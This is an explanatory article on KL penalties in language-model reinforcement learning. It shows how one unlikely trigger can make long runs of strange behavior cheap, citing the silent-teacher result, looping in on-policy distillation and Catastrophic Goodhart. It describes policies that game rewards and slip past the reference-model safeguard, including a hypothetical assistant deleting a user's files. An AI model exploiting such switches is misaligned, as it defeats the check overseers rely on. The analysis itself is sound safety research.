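# How a few unlikely tokens can make later strange behavior cheap under a KL penalty

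## The KL penalty and the reference model

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring procedure returns a number (the reward), and the training algorithm raises the probability of whatever led to high rewards. Companies that build language models use it late in training, when a model can already write fluent text. This training changes the policy, a rule that gives every possible next action a probability. In a language model, the actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the policy is the model itself. The model gives each possible next token a probability based on the text so far. The software draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer or the conversation is over. One such run is called an episode.

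The reward usually stands in for something that nobody knows how to write down. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed people four continuations of a text at a time, asked which was best, and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the answer. The reward model then graded about two million episodes, while people made at most 60,000 comparisons. This method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe a reward model as "always a proxy" for the preferences behind it. The policies that Ziegler and colleagues trained to summarize articles mostly copied whole sentences, perhaps because some of the labelers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

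A reward from an automatic checker, such as a program that marks math answers, can still differ from what we want, just as a reward based on human taste can. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyzes a checker that accepts some wrong answers. If the policy shifts probability from right answers to wrong ones that the checker also accepts, the reward doesn't change.

Enough optimization exposes the difference between the proxy and the real goal. Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, gives these examples from language models: repeated text, sudden switches of language, and math that reads well but reaches an extremely wrong answer. Korbak and colleagues add that even a perfect reward would cause problems, because the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring text, or on a few that tie.

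The standard remedy is to keep a frozen copy of a model beside the policy and penalize the policy for drifting away from it. This frozen model is called the reference model, though Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) call it the base policy in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Ziegler and colleagues started the policy as an exact copy of the reference model and gave several reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style experiments, they also needed the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labelers judged only style.

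### The charge for one step

The charge is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short. For a single step it is the average, over what the policy does, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's:

KL(policy || reference) = sum over actions *a* of policy(*a*) × ln[ policy(*a*) / reference(*a*) ]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose an assistant can open a message in only two ways, and the reference model gives "Hello" a probability of 99% and "Ahoy" 1%. The charge then depends on how often the policy says "Ahoy":

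| Policy's probability of "Ahoy" | KL in nats |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 |
| 1% (same as the reference) | 0 |
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 1.61 |
| 100% | 4.61 |

The last row is ln(1/0.01). In general, making an event certain when the reference model gives it probability *p* adds ln(1/*p*) nats to the KL. Dropping "Ahoy" altogether adds almost nothing, while adopting it adds a lot, because the KL is an average over the policy's own actions and so gives most weight to those that the policy favors and the reference model doesn't. If the reference model gave "Ahoy" a probability of exactly zero, any use of it would make the KL infinite.

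Training code rarely computes the whole sum, and instead uses the log-ratio of only the token that the policy produced. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model's score is applied once, at the end of the text, and the KL penalty is applied at each token. The penalty on a single token can be negative. For the policy that produces "Ahoy" half the time, the penalty is 3.91 nats for each "Ahoy" and −0.68 for each "Hello", which averages to the 1.61 in the table. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that an estimate from a limited sample can therefore be negative, though the true KL never is.

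### The charge for a whole episode

A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the KL between two models over complete episodes breaks up into steps:

KL of the episode = sum over steps *t* of the expected KL at step *t*, with histories drawn from the policy

This is the chain rule, and *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives it for language models. Take the policy that says "Ahoy" half the time, and suppose its second word contributes 0.2 nats after "Hello" and 1.0 nat after "Ahoy". The episode's total is 1.61 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0, or about 2.21 nats. Because the histories are drawn from the policy, those that begin with "Ahoy" get half the weight in the average for the second word, even though the reference model would begin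 that way only one time in a hundred.

So the penalty at each step depends on what the policy has already written. In Lambert's sample code, the policy first generates a complete text. The code then runs that text through both models to get the probability each one gives to every token, given all the tokens before it. The calculation never uses the text that a person would have written instead. Once the policy has opened with "Ahoy, matey", the reference model predicts how a message with that opening would continue, and pirate talk is then fairly likely. The policy may keep it up for pages while adding little to the penalty it received for the opening.

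The same holds in a conversation, where part of the history comes from someone else. The other party's words add nothing to the policy's KL penalty, but they change what the reference model predicts. Cohen and colleagues account for this by defining the KL as the largest total that any possible observations could produce.

A token affects an episode's total KL penalty both through its own penalty and by changing the penalties on the tokens after it. Entesari and colleagues separate these two effects in the gradient of the episode's KL (the direction in which a small adjustment to the policy changes the KL fastest). Minimizing the total can push the policy toward earlier tokens after which the behavior it would produce anyway adds little to the penalty.

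### A coefficient or a budget

KL divergence is commonly used to constrain training in two ways. The more familiar is a penalty with a coefficient, usually written β. Training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. At β = 0.05, one more nat of divergence improves this objective if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.05. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each complete text by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.05, the probability of a text with full reward relative to one with no reward increases by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. Any text that has probability zero under the reference model also has probability zero under the optimal policy.

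The alternative is a KL budget, a fixed number of nats that the policy may accumulate over an episode, distributed across steps in any way. Cohen and colleagues used budgets of 10 and 20 nats for conversations of up to 256 tokens. They had tried a constant KL penalty per token but couldn't tune it. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so large that the agent learned nothing.

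In some of their runs, Ziegler and colleagues set a target KL, such as 8 nats for a 24-token continuation, and used a controller that raised β when the KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below. That target averages a third of a nat per token, but the KL didn't have to be spread evenly across the tokens.

The penalty coefficient β also limits the total KL. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that if the reward can't exceed 1, and training starts from the reference model and follows the exact gradient, the KL never rises above (1 − *p*)/β, where *p* is the reference model's average reward. At β = 0.05, that is at most 20 nats. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that with a mediocre reference model, a strong penalty holds down the policy's performance, while a weak penalty lets the policy exploit mistakes in the reward.

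Not everyone uses the penalty any more. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were under KL regularization to a purely predictive base policy. Most RLHF implementations still include the penalty, according to Lambert's chapter, but Lambert reports in *Lecture 10*, a set of 2026 slides, that it is disappearing from the training of agents that use tools. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have no reference model. Lambert's own group set β to zero after finding that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. What follows therefore applies to systems whose developers rely on a reference model, and to proposals for using one as a safety measure.

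### Whom the reference model imitates

The demonstrators are the people whose behavior the reference model learned to reproduce. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, they were mostly contractors. OpenAI hired about 40 of them to write example answers to prompts and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results, using about 13,000 training prompts. The fine-tuned model then served as the reference for reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-2, which was trained on web pages, and for the style tasks they trained it further on books, so their demonstrators were the people who wrote those texts. Lambert notes that the reference is most often a model instruction-tuned in a similar way to InstructGPT, though it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning, which makes it less of a pure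 imitator.

Cohen and colleagues assume only that the demonstrators can be relied on to avoid the particular outcomes the designers fear, not that they are good people in every respect. But a person can't state a probability for every token during training, so the reference model estimates those probabilities instead. Its estimates may be poor in situations that no demonstrator ever faced. There, it might give an action a much higher probability than the person would, which would make the KL penalty for that action much smaller than it would be under the person's own probabilities.

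### Why the penalty ought to keep a policy safe

There is a good case for the KL penalty as a safety measure. If the demonstrators would never do some terrible thing, a model that has learned to imitate them should give it a tiny probability, and a policy that stays close to that model can't give it a much larger one. Designers therefore don't have to list the terrible things in advance or notice where the reward goes wrong. Cohen and colleagues sum up the principle in their title, "RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do."

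If the reference model gives an outcome probability zero, then every policy with a finite KL divergence from it must do the same. Some other measures of distance don't guarantee this. For example, a limit of one percentage point on the difference between the two models' probabilities would let the policy produce that outcome 1% of the time.

For outcomes that are merely unlikely, the protection depends on the total KL and on how often the reference model produces them. Grouping all possible episodes into bad ones and the rest can't increase the KL, so the two-action formula from the table limits how often the bad ones occur. If the reference model produces a bad episode one time in a million, a policy with a total KL of 0.1 nats can raise that to about 1.2%. The limit is 9.5% with 1 nat and about 76% with 10 nats, the smaller of the budgets that Cohen and colleagues used. *Verifier Errors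 in RLVR* uses a cruder inequality to reach the same conclusion, that a KL bound keeps bad behavior rare only when the bound and the reference model's own rate of bad behavior are both small.

Cohen and colleagues trained a policy in a setting that shows how this can go wrong. The policy plays the teacher in a text-chat lesson, and its reward is how positive the student's replies sound. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns half marks. The reference model predicts how such chats continue. At the start, it assigns a low probability to a teacher who says nothing, so silence incurs a large KL penalty. After a few blank turns from both sides, another blank turn becomes the most likely continuation, and the penalty for silence becomes small. The policy learned to use its KL budget early to go quiet, and then to stay quiet. A human teacher would presumably have spoken up at some point, but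 the penalty for each later silence depended on the reference model's prediction for a lesson in which the talking had already stopped.

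## How one unlikely step can pay for a long run of behavior

The silent teacher had made a *context switch*, which is one or a few actions that are unlikely under the reference model and after which its predictions change lastingly. According to Cohen and colleagues, the KL from such a switch comes upfront, and later actions add very little.

The KL penalty for this behavior has three parts. The *trigger penalty* is the KL needed to bring about the unusual context. In that context, the reference model usually allows several behaviors, and singling out one of them adds a *selection penalty*. The *running penalty* is the KL that each later step adds to keep the behavior going. It matters most in a long episode because it recurs at every step, while the other two arise only once.

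### The cost of the trigger

Take a policy that opens with an action of reference probability *p* and from then on copies the reference model exactly. The opening costs ln(1/*p*) nats, like any event made certain. At every later step the two models give identical probabilities, so the step adds nothing. By the chain rule:

total KL = ln(1/*p*) + 0 + 0 + … = ln(1/*p*)

The total KL doesn't depend on the length of the episode. If *p* is 0.001, the total is 6.91 nats whether the policy continues for 100 tokens or 10,000. But the average per token falls from 0.069 nats to 0.0007, so a drastic switch can look negligible in a long episode. Cohen and colleagues advise people who fine-tune language models to think about the total KL rather than the KL per token.

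Calculating the KL over whole texts gives the same result. Every text that this policy can write is 1/*p* times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, so the log-ratio is ln(1/*p*) in every episode, not just on average. No policy that makes the opening certain can have a smaller KL, because the KL of the later steps can't be negative.

A trigger may be several tokens long. Because the tokens' probabilities multiply, three tokens with a probability of 0.1 each add the same 6.91 nats of KL divergence as one token with a probability of 0.001.

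The policy may also switch in only some episodes. If it takes the unlikely action with probability *q*, and otherwise chooses among the remaining actions as the reference model would, the total is

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Again, the steps after the first add nothing to the KL divergence. With *p* at 0.001, the divergence is 0.37 nats if the policy switches in a tenth of episodes, 2.76 if it switches in half of them, and 6.91 if it switches in all of them. A KL limit too low for the policy to switch every time therefore still allows it to switch occasionally.

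The policy can also switch to strange behavior later in a conversation. Cohen and colleagues point out in an appendix that if it copies the reference model for the first 900 turns, it still has its whole KL budget at turn 901. Waiting shortens the run of strange behavior, but it can be worthwhile if the trigger becomes more likely under the reference model. If the trigger's reference probability rises from 0.001 to 0.05, the switch uses 3.00 nats of the budget instead of 6.91.

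### Choosing a behavior and keeping it up

A policy that copies the reference model after the trigger produces what usually follows it, which may not earn the reward. Suppose the reward model for the earlier assistant that can open with "Ahoy" gives high scores to messages in verse. The reference probability of "Ahoy" is 1%, so always opening with it contributes 4.61 nats to the KL divergence. If one in ten of the reference model's "Ahoy" messages continues in verse, writing verse every time adds ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Suppose exclamation marks also raise the score a little, and the policy uses slightly more of them than the reference model would, adding 0.001 nats per token. Over 2,000 tokens, this adds 2 nats, for a total of 8.91 nats.

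Writing verse after an ordinary "Hello" would incur a larger KL penalty than writing it after "Ahoy". If the reference model continues a "Hello" message in verse only one time in a million, always doing so incurs a penalty of 13.8 nats. Counting both openings, the reference model writes verse about one time in a thousand, so the smallest possible penalty for always writing verse is ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats. This equals the penalty for the trigger plus the penalty for selection. The policy that achieves this minimum reproduces the reference model's own verse messages in their usual proportions, and 99.9% of those begin with "Ahoy". A good trigger is therefore the opening that most often precedes the behavior in the reference model's own output.

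The boundaries between the three contributions to the KL penalty are partly arbitrary, since a single token can both bring about a context and narrow down what happens in it, and the penalty depends only on the total. But the distinction between one-time and recurring contributions matters more as episodes get longer, because recurring ones can keep adding to the total. Whether a recurring contribution stays small depends on the reference model.

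### A thousand strange replies under four reference models

Consider a policy that gives the same strange reply at each of 1,000 turns, and count each reply as one action. The policy is certain of its reply, so each turn adds ln(1/*r*) nats, where *r* is the reference model's probability for that reply at that turn. The total depends on what happens to *r* as the replies pile up:

| Reference model's probability for the reply | 1 turn | 1,000 turns | 1,000,000 turns |
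|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.001 | 6.91 nats | 6,908 | 6.9 million |
| Always 0.99 | 0.01 | 10.05 | 10,050 |
| Laplace's rule, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) | 0.69 | 6.91 | 13.8 |
| Bayesian mixture, *w* = 0.02 | at most 3.91 | at most 3.91 | at most 3.91 |

If the reference model's probability for each reply stays at 0.001, the model never adjusts to what has happened, and the KL penalty works as its designers hoped. A run of 1,000 replies would then need 6,908 nats, which is more than any realistic budget. A constant probability of 0.99 looks like near-complete agreement, and 1,000 replies need only about 10 nats, but 10,000 replies would still need about 100. If the reference model always leaves even a 1% chance of something else, a long enough run will exceed any fixed budget.

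Laplace's rule is a simple way of learning from repetition. After *n* turns that have all brought the strange reply, it gives the next one a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The first reply costs ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the hundredth about 0.01 and the thousandth about 0.001. The probabilities multiply neatly:

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 1,000/1,001 = 1/1,001

so the total is ln 1,001, or 6.91 nats. By coincidence, that is what a single reply costs when the probability is stuck at 0.001.

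Under Laplace's rule the total never stops growing, but it grows slowly, adding about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in the number of replies. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, explains that the rule follows from assuming the reply has a fixed but unknown rate, with every rate between 0 and 100% equally likely beforehand. A rate of exactly 100% then starts with zero weight, and no amount of evidence can raise it. Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and still got a chance of about one in 1.8 million that the sun wouldn't rise the next day. Hutter shows that putting half of the initial weight on exactly 100% solves the problem. In the example here, the total for the strange replies would then never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many there were.

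That repair turns the predictor into a *Bayesian mixture* with "always" among its hypotheses. A Bayesian mixture averages the predictions of many hypotheses and weights each by how well it has predicted so far. Let *w* be the weight of the hypothesis "always this reply" just before the run begins. That hypothesis gives the whole run a probability of 1, so it contributes *w* × 1 to the mixture's probability for the run. The other hypotheses can only add to this. So:

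mixture's probability for the run ≥ *w*

total KL = ln(1/mixture's probability for the run) ≤ ln(1/*w*)

The bound doesn't depend on the number of turns. Each reply can only raise the total penalty, and the total can't pass ln(1/*w*), so the penalty for later replies must shrink toward zero. The bound also grows slowly as *w* shrinks. A hypothesis with a weight of one in a million limits the total to 13.8 nats, which is the penalty for just two replies if the probability stays at 0.001.

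The behavior can also vary from reply to reply. Hutter gives the same bound for hypotheses that make random choices. A policy that copies one of the mixture's hypotheses has an expected total KL of at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that hypothesis's weight. If one hypothesis describes a rude but inventive writer, a policy can be rude in a new way at every turn and stay within the bound. Cohen and colleagues base their theorem about KL penalties on this property of mixtures.

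### Two sources, worked through

A mixture of two hypotheses is enough to show the KL penalties collapse. Suppose the reference model's training left two possible sources for the replies. Source H, with a weight of 0.98, is an ordinary person who replies with only "ok" at one turn in a thousand. Source S, with a weight of 0.02, always replies with only "ok". Now suppose the policy writes "ok" at every turn.

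At the first turn, the mixture's probability for "ok" is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02098, and ln(1/0.02098) is 3.86 nats. Nearly all of that probability comes from S, even though S started with only 2% of the weight.

The reply then changes the weights. "Ok" is 1,000 times as likely under S as under H, so the odds on S rise from 1:49 to 1,000:49. The weight on S is now 0.02/0.02098, or 95.3%. The mixture's probability for a second "ok" is 0.953 × 1 + 0.047 × 0.001, or about 95.3%, so that "ok" adds only about 0.05 nats to the KL divergence. It also multiplies the odds on S by another 1,000.

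| Turn | Weight of S before the reply | KL added by "ok" | KL added if H were the only source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3.86 nats | 6.91 |
| 2 | 95.3% | 0.05 | 6.91 |
| 3 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 6.91 |
| 4 to 1,000, together | more than 99.999% | less than 0.0000001 | 6,887 |

The total approaches but never exceeds ln 50, or 3.91 nats. With H alone, it would be 6,908 nats, so a 2% doubt about who is writing reduces the total by a factor of more than 1,700.

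Suppose S writes "ok" at 90% of turns instead of always. A policy that writes "ok" every time then adds ln(1/0.9), about 0.105 nats, to the KL at each turn, even after S has essentially all the weight. Over 1,000 turns, that adds about 105 nats to the original 3.91. A policy that copies S faithfully, including the one turn in ten with some other reply, still stays within 3.91 nats. The low total therefore depends on matching what S would actually do, and producing the behavior more consistently than S does adds KL at every turn.

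In the second case, the conversation starts normally. If S always writes "ok", a single ordinary reply rules it out, so a policy that switches to "ok" at turn 500 gets no benefit from S. A normal start also raises the penalty under Laplace's rule. After 1,000 ordinary replies, 1,000 strange ones add about 1,383 nats instead of 6.91, because the rule keeps averaging the old replies with the new. A mixture can avoid this if some of its hypotheses allow for a change partway through. Suppose S writes like H until some turn, drawn at random from the 1,000, and only "ok" from then on. If the policy starts writing "ok" at turn 500, the first "ok" adds 6.9 nats to the penalty, the second 3.9 and the third 0.05, for a total of about 10.8. The increase over 3.91 is roughly the number of nats needed to specify one starting turn out of 1,000.

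Trained neural networks can behave like predictors that allow for sudden changes. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict streams of zeros and ones in which the share of ones changed abruptly at unmarked points. The networks learned to predict about as well as a Bayesian mixture over the possible points of change, and they adapted quickly after each change. The networks were small and the data artificial, but the training reduced prediction error, which is also how language models learn to imitate text.

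### The running cost in trained language models

Measurements of per-token KL during a long run of behavior in language models come from a related technique, on-policy distillation. A student model writes a response, a teacher model assigns its own probabilities to every token in it, and training reduces the student's KL from the teacher. The student corresponds to the policy and the teacher to the reference model, but there is no separate reward.

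Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mismatch Matters* that, on a fixed set of math problems, the share of student responses with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% before this training to 48.4% after it. In one response, the student wrote "You are a helpful assistant" over and over, and the median KL per token fell to 0.0004 nats. At that rate, 10,000 more tokens would add only 4 nats, although the total could be higher because a few high-KL tokens would barely affect the median.

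To test whether the repetition itself was responsible, Yu and colleagues cut the repeated phrase out of each natural loop, built new openings with different numbers of repetitions, and measured the KL on the same tokens afterward. Sixteen repetitions made the KL 63 times smaller. When the teacher continued the student's loops with its own most likely tokens, it kept the loop going in 93% of cases. The teacher wouldn't normally answer a math problem this way, but after enough repetition it predicts more repetition. Neither the problems nor the training objective specified loops. Yu and colleagues conjecture that the students drifted into them because the teacher's predictions are easy to match inside a loop.

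Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, sampled 100 responses early in training and 100 near the end, and found at least one long stretch of low KL in more than 60% of them. After such a stretch, the KL often stayed below its earlier level. But the KL is also low when the student reasons correctly and the teacher would have written much the same, so a low KL alone isn't enough to tell whether the two models agree on something sensible.

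An unusual context doesn't guarantee a low KL penalty per token either. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also shows a loop in which the teacher's predictions stay close to the student's. Across long responses in general, however, the paper reports that the gaps between the two models vary more at later positions and include more extreme values. In some unusual contexts, the reference model spreads its probability over many continuations or favors a different one from the policy's. For the penalty to stay low after a switch, the policy has to reach a context in which the reference model gives high probability to what the policy does next.

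### Steady drift and single acts

A policy can also use up its KL budget by drifting slightly from the reference model at every token. A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens allows about 0.04 nats per token, enough to raise some choice from 10% to roughly 19% every time it comes up. The policy would still be recognizable as the reference model, but with a noticeable habit. Used all at once, the same 10 nats can guarantee a trigger that the reference model would produce one time in 22,026. Doubling the episode length halves the KL available for drift at each token, whereas a switch that adds no KL after the trigger lasts twice as long.

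Reinforcement learning often changes a model's predictions unevenly across tokens. In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared models trained on math problems with their base models, token by token, using a symmetric measure related to the KL. One training method left the two models' predictions nearly identical at more than 83% of positions, and another at more than 98%. The differences were largest on average near the start of a response. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers changed predictions much more widely. When the team let the base model write but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with tokens from the trained model, its accuracy gradually rose to match the trained model's.

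A few tokens can redirect a long text that the base model otherwise writes by itself. The decisive tokens were scattered through the responses, and performance improved gradually as the team inserted more of them, so this isn't quite the same as a context switch, where performance would jump after a single trigger. The method with the wider changes also used no KL penalty, so a penalty isn't needed to produce this sparse pattern.

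Suppose an assistant deletes a user's file and then returns to normal work, and the reference model's probability for another deletion is still 0.001. One deletion adds 6.91 nats to the KL penalty, the same as a trigger of that probability. Ten deletions add 69 nats, because each is as unlikely as the first. If the first deletion had instead made more deletions the likely continuation, the other nine might have added almost nothing.

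If an unlikely act is not followed by repetition that adds little KL, all the reward has to come from the act itself. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies can get arbitrarily high reward this way despite the KL penalty, while being no more useful than the base model, if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. This means that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger. The KL needed can be very small. Suppose that in one episode out of a thousand, a policy produces a text that the reference model would write one time in a billion. By the formula for occasional switching, its KL is only about 0.013 nats, but a mistaken score of a million for that text would raise the average reward by 1,000.

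The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, which rules out this trick. If the reward can't exceed 1, the rare text adds at most 0.001 to the average. A context switch, by contrast, doesn't need extremely high scores. The silent teacher got only half the maximum score for each empty reply, but it could get that score again at the next turn.

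## Why a reference model goes along with strange behavior once it has begun

A reference model learns to continue text the way similar text in its training data continued, and the likely continuation of strange text may be more strange text for four reasons. First, the earlier text is evidence about who is writing, and a strange writer will probably stay strange. Second, language models copy from their context. Third, they fall back on generic predictions when the input is unfamiliar. Fourth, odd text may raise the probability that the author is a machine, which might do things that no demonstrator would. Experiments bear on the first three reasons, but the fourth is so far only an argument.

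### Evidence about the writer

A language model learns from documents by many authors, and the opening of a document helps predict the rest. If the first paragraph of a restaurant review is sarcastic, the second probably will be too. This inference works well when the same author wrote both paragraphs. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy wrote the opening, and the reference model receives it in the KL calculation as ordinary text, with nothing to mark the tokens as the policy's choices rather than a demonstrator's.

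*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) analyzes what goes wrong when a model that learned by watching an expert starts to act for itself. Its smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model doesn't know, so it picks each box half the time. But once it has picked box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, even though the chance is still 50%, because the expert in its data opened box 1 only when the prize was there.

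Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion and trace it to one term in Bayes' rule. To update the weight of a hypothesis, the model multiplies it by the probability of the action under that hypothesis and by the probability of the result. The first factor should be included only when an expert chose the action. The model chooses its own actions without the information an expert has, so it should treat only their results as evidence.

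Their second example shows how the error builds up. An expert knows which of five slot-machine arms is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each other arm 10% of the time. The best arm pays out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. An imitator that counts its own choices as evidence makes an arm six times as likely to be the best, relative to any other arm, just by pulling it. A pull that wins nothing divides those odds by three. So a losing pull still doubles the odds on the arm that lost:

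| Losing pulls of the same arm | Probability that it is the best arm, counting choices as evidence | Probability counting only the payouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |

Ortega and colleagues ran the imitator three times each way, for 20 rounds per run. When it counted its choices, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of those two, it pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds and won five times. When it counted only payouts, it ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs.

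Suppose this imitator is the reference model, and a policy keeps pulling the same wrong arm. With repeated pulls, the reference probability of pulling that arm again rises from 20% toward 60%, the rate at which the expert pulls a favorite arm, and the KL penalty per pull falls from 1.61 nats toward 0.51. If the reference model counted only payouts, the probability would instead fall toward 10% and the penalty would rise toward 2.30 nats. With the same correction in the earlier example with two possible writers of "ok", every "ok" would add 3.86 nats, instead of only the first.

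This effect is weaker when the rest of the context is informative. Ortega and colleagues point out that the two calculations nearly agree if the other party's replies reveal the hidden fact. The problem arises when those replies are ambiguous or absent. They propose letting the model act during training while an expert says, at each point, what the expert would have done. This requires an available expert, and they considered the problem open when there are only recordings of past behavior, which are what most reference models learn from.

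### Do language models infer like this?

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proved that an idealized language model would go along with strange behavior once it had begun. In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. In their setup, each training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual order of facts in a short biography, which determines how its words follow one another. A model that fits such data perfectly has to update the relative probabilities of the concepts as it processes each word.

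"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" analyzes prompts that are very unlikely as documents. "Albert Einstein was German" followed by "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" is odd, because a biography would go on from Einstein's nationality to his occupation. The paper's theorem shows that the model's top prediction still approaches the right one as examples accumulate, as long as each example provides more information about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples take away. Similarly, in a context switch, even a very improbable trigger can be strong evidence for one kind of source, because the update depends on how much more likely the text is under that source than under the others.

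Xie and colleagues then trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. With 64 examples, it was 60% for a 4-layer Transformer and 85% for a 16-layer one. The networks learned nothing from the examples when the training text had only one concept, or when the prompts followed concepts that weren't in the training text. If real reference models are similar, a trigger can make them imitate a kind of writer found in their training data, but can't easily make them imitate a new kind.

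*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that the theorem doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the idea on a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They filled the context with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answers yes-or-no questions about itself as, say, a psychopath or a narcissist would. Then they measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character. The experimenters supplied the earlier answers but put them in the assistant's turns, where a policy's own answers would be.

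As the number of examples grew, the probability of staying in character rose slowly, then steeply around 50%, and then leveled off. Bayes' rule predicts this shape when the evidence from each example adds to the log odds. A formula based on the rule gave probabilities that had a correlation of 0.98 with those measured on held-out data. Each further example counted for less, so the model needed more examples than strict Bayesian updating would. Bigelow and colleagues chose personas they expected the model to adopt within 128 examples, so the result doesn't show that it would adopt every persona.

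Other tests came out worse for the Bayesian view. Suppose a Bayesian predictor sees 50 coin flips, makes up the next 25, and then predicts one more. Averaged over many trials, its prediction should be the same as before it made up any flips, since those flips contain no information about the coin. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, checked this in models including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most models passed with 25 made-up flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but they failed more often with 100. When the test used numbers drawn from a bell curve instead of coin flips, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed even over short stretches.

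The Bayesian account predicts the direction of the change better than its exact size. An exact mixture has a fixed limit on the total KL, but a language model whose predictions drift as its text gets longer does not, and this drift could either lower or raise the KL penalty for strange behavior.

### Copying

The KL penalty for repetition can fall even when there is no writer to identify. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave sentences repeated up to 100 times to a language model with 750 million parameters, trained on more than 100 million words of Wikipedia text. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random words. At each repetition, they compared every token's probability with its probability in the sentence's first appearance.

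A single earlier copy raised more than 90% of the token probabilities in all three sets. Further copies raised them more, up to a ceiling. Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement. By contrast, only about 0.02% of the human-written sentences in the same Wikipedia collection immediately repeat the one before.

The effect was weaker for sentences to which the model initially assigned low probability. The probability of Wikipedia and book sentences rose quickly and leveled off at a high value, while that of random words rose less. This would be an important limit on context switches, since the behavior that worries designers is initially improbable under the reference model. A policy could then repeat bland text with little KL penalty, but could not do the same with bizarre text.

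Larger models seem to lack this limit. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, repeated the test on two families of models with up to 65 billion parameters. After ten repetitions, even strings of random words had probabilities close to one. The researchers suggest that larger models and far more training text explain the difference, but they overstate the gap in size because they give the earlier model 150 million parameters instead of 750 million. In an example with a 7-billion-parameter model, repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" from 3% to almost 100%. For a policy that always wrote "A" there, the KL penalty for that token would fall from 3.5 nats to almost nothing.

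Inexact copies also make the repeated tokens more likely. Yan and colleagues kept two tokens of a random sentence and replaced all the others at each repetition. Within several repetitions, the probability of the second token rose from about zero to 0.4 when the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 when other words separated them. A policy could therefore vary most of its wording and still get some of the reduction in KL penalty on the parts that stay the same.

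Yan and colleagues counted words in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and found that the more often a word has already occurred in a passage, the more likely it is to occur again. For example, an article about volcanoes keeps using the word "lava". A model trained to predict such text learns this pattern and apparently extends it to whole sentences, even though the pattern doesn't hold for whole sentences in human writing.

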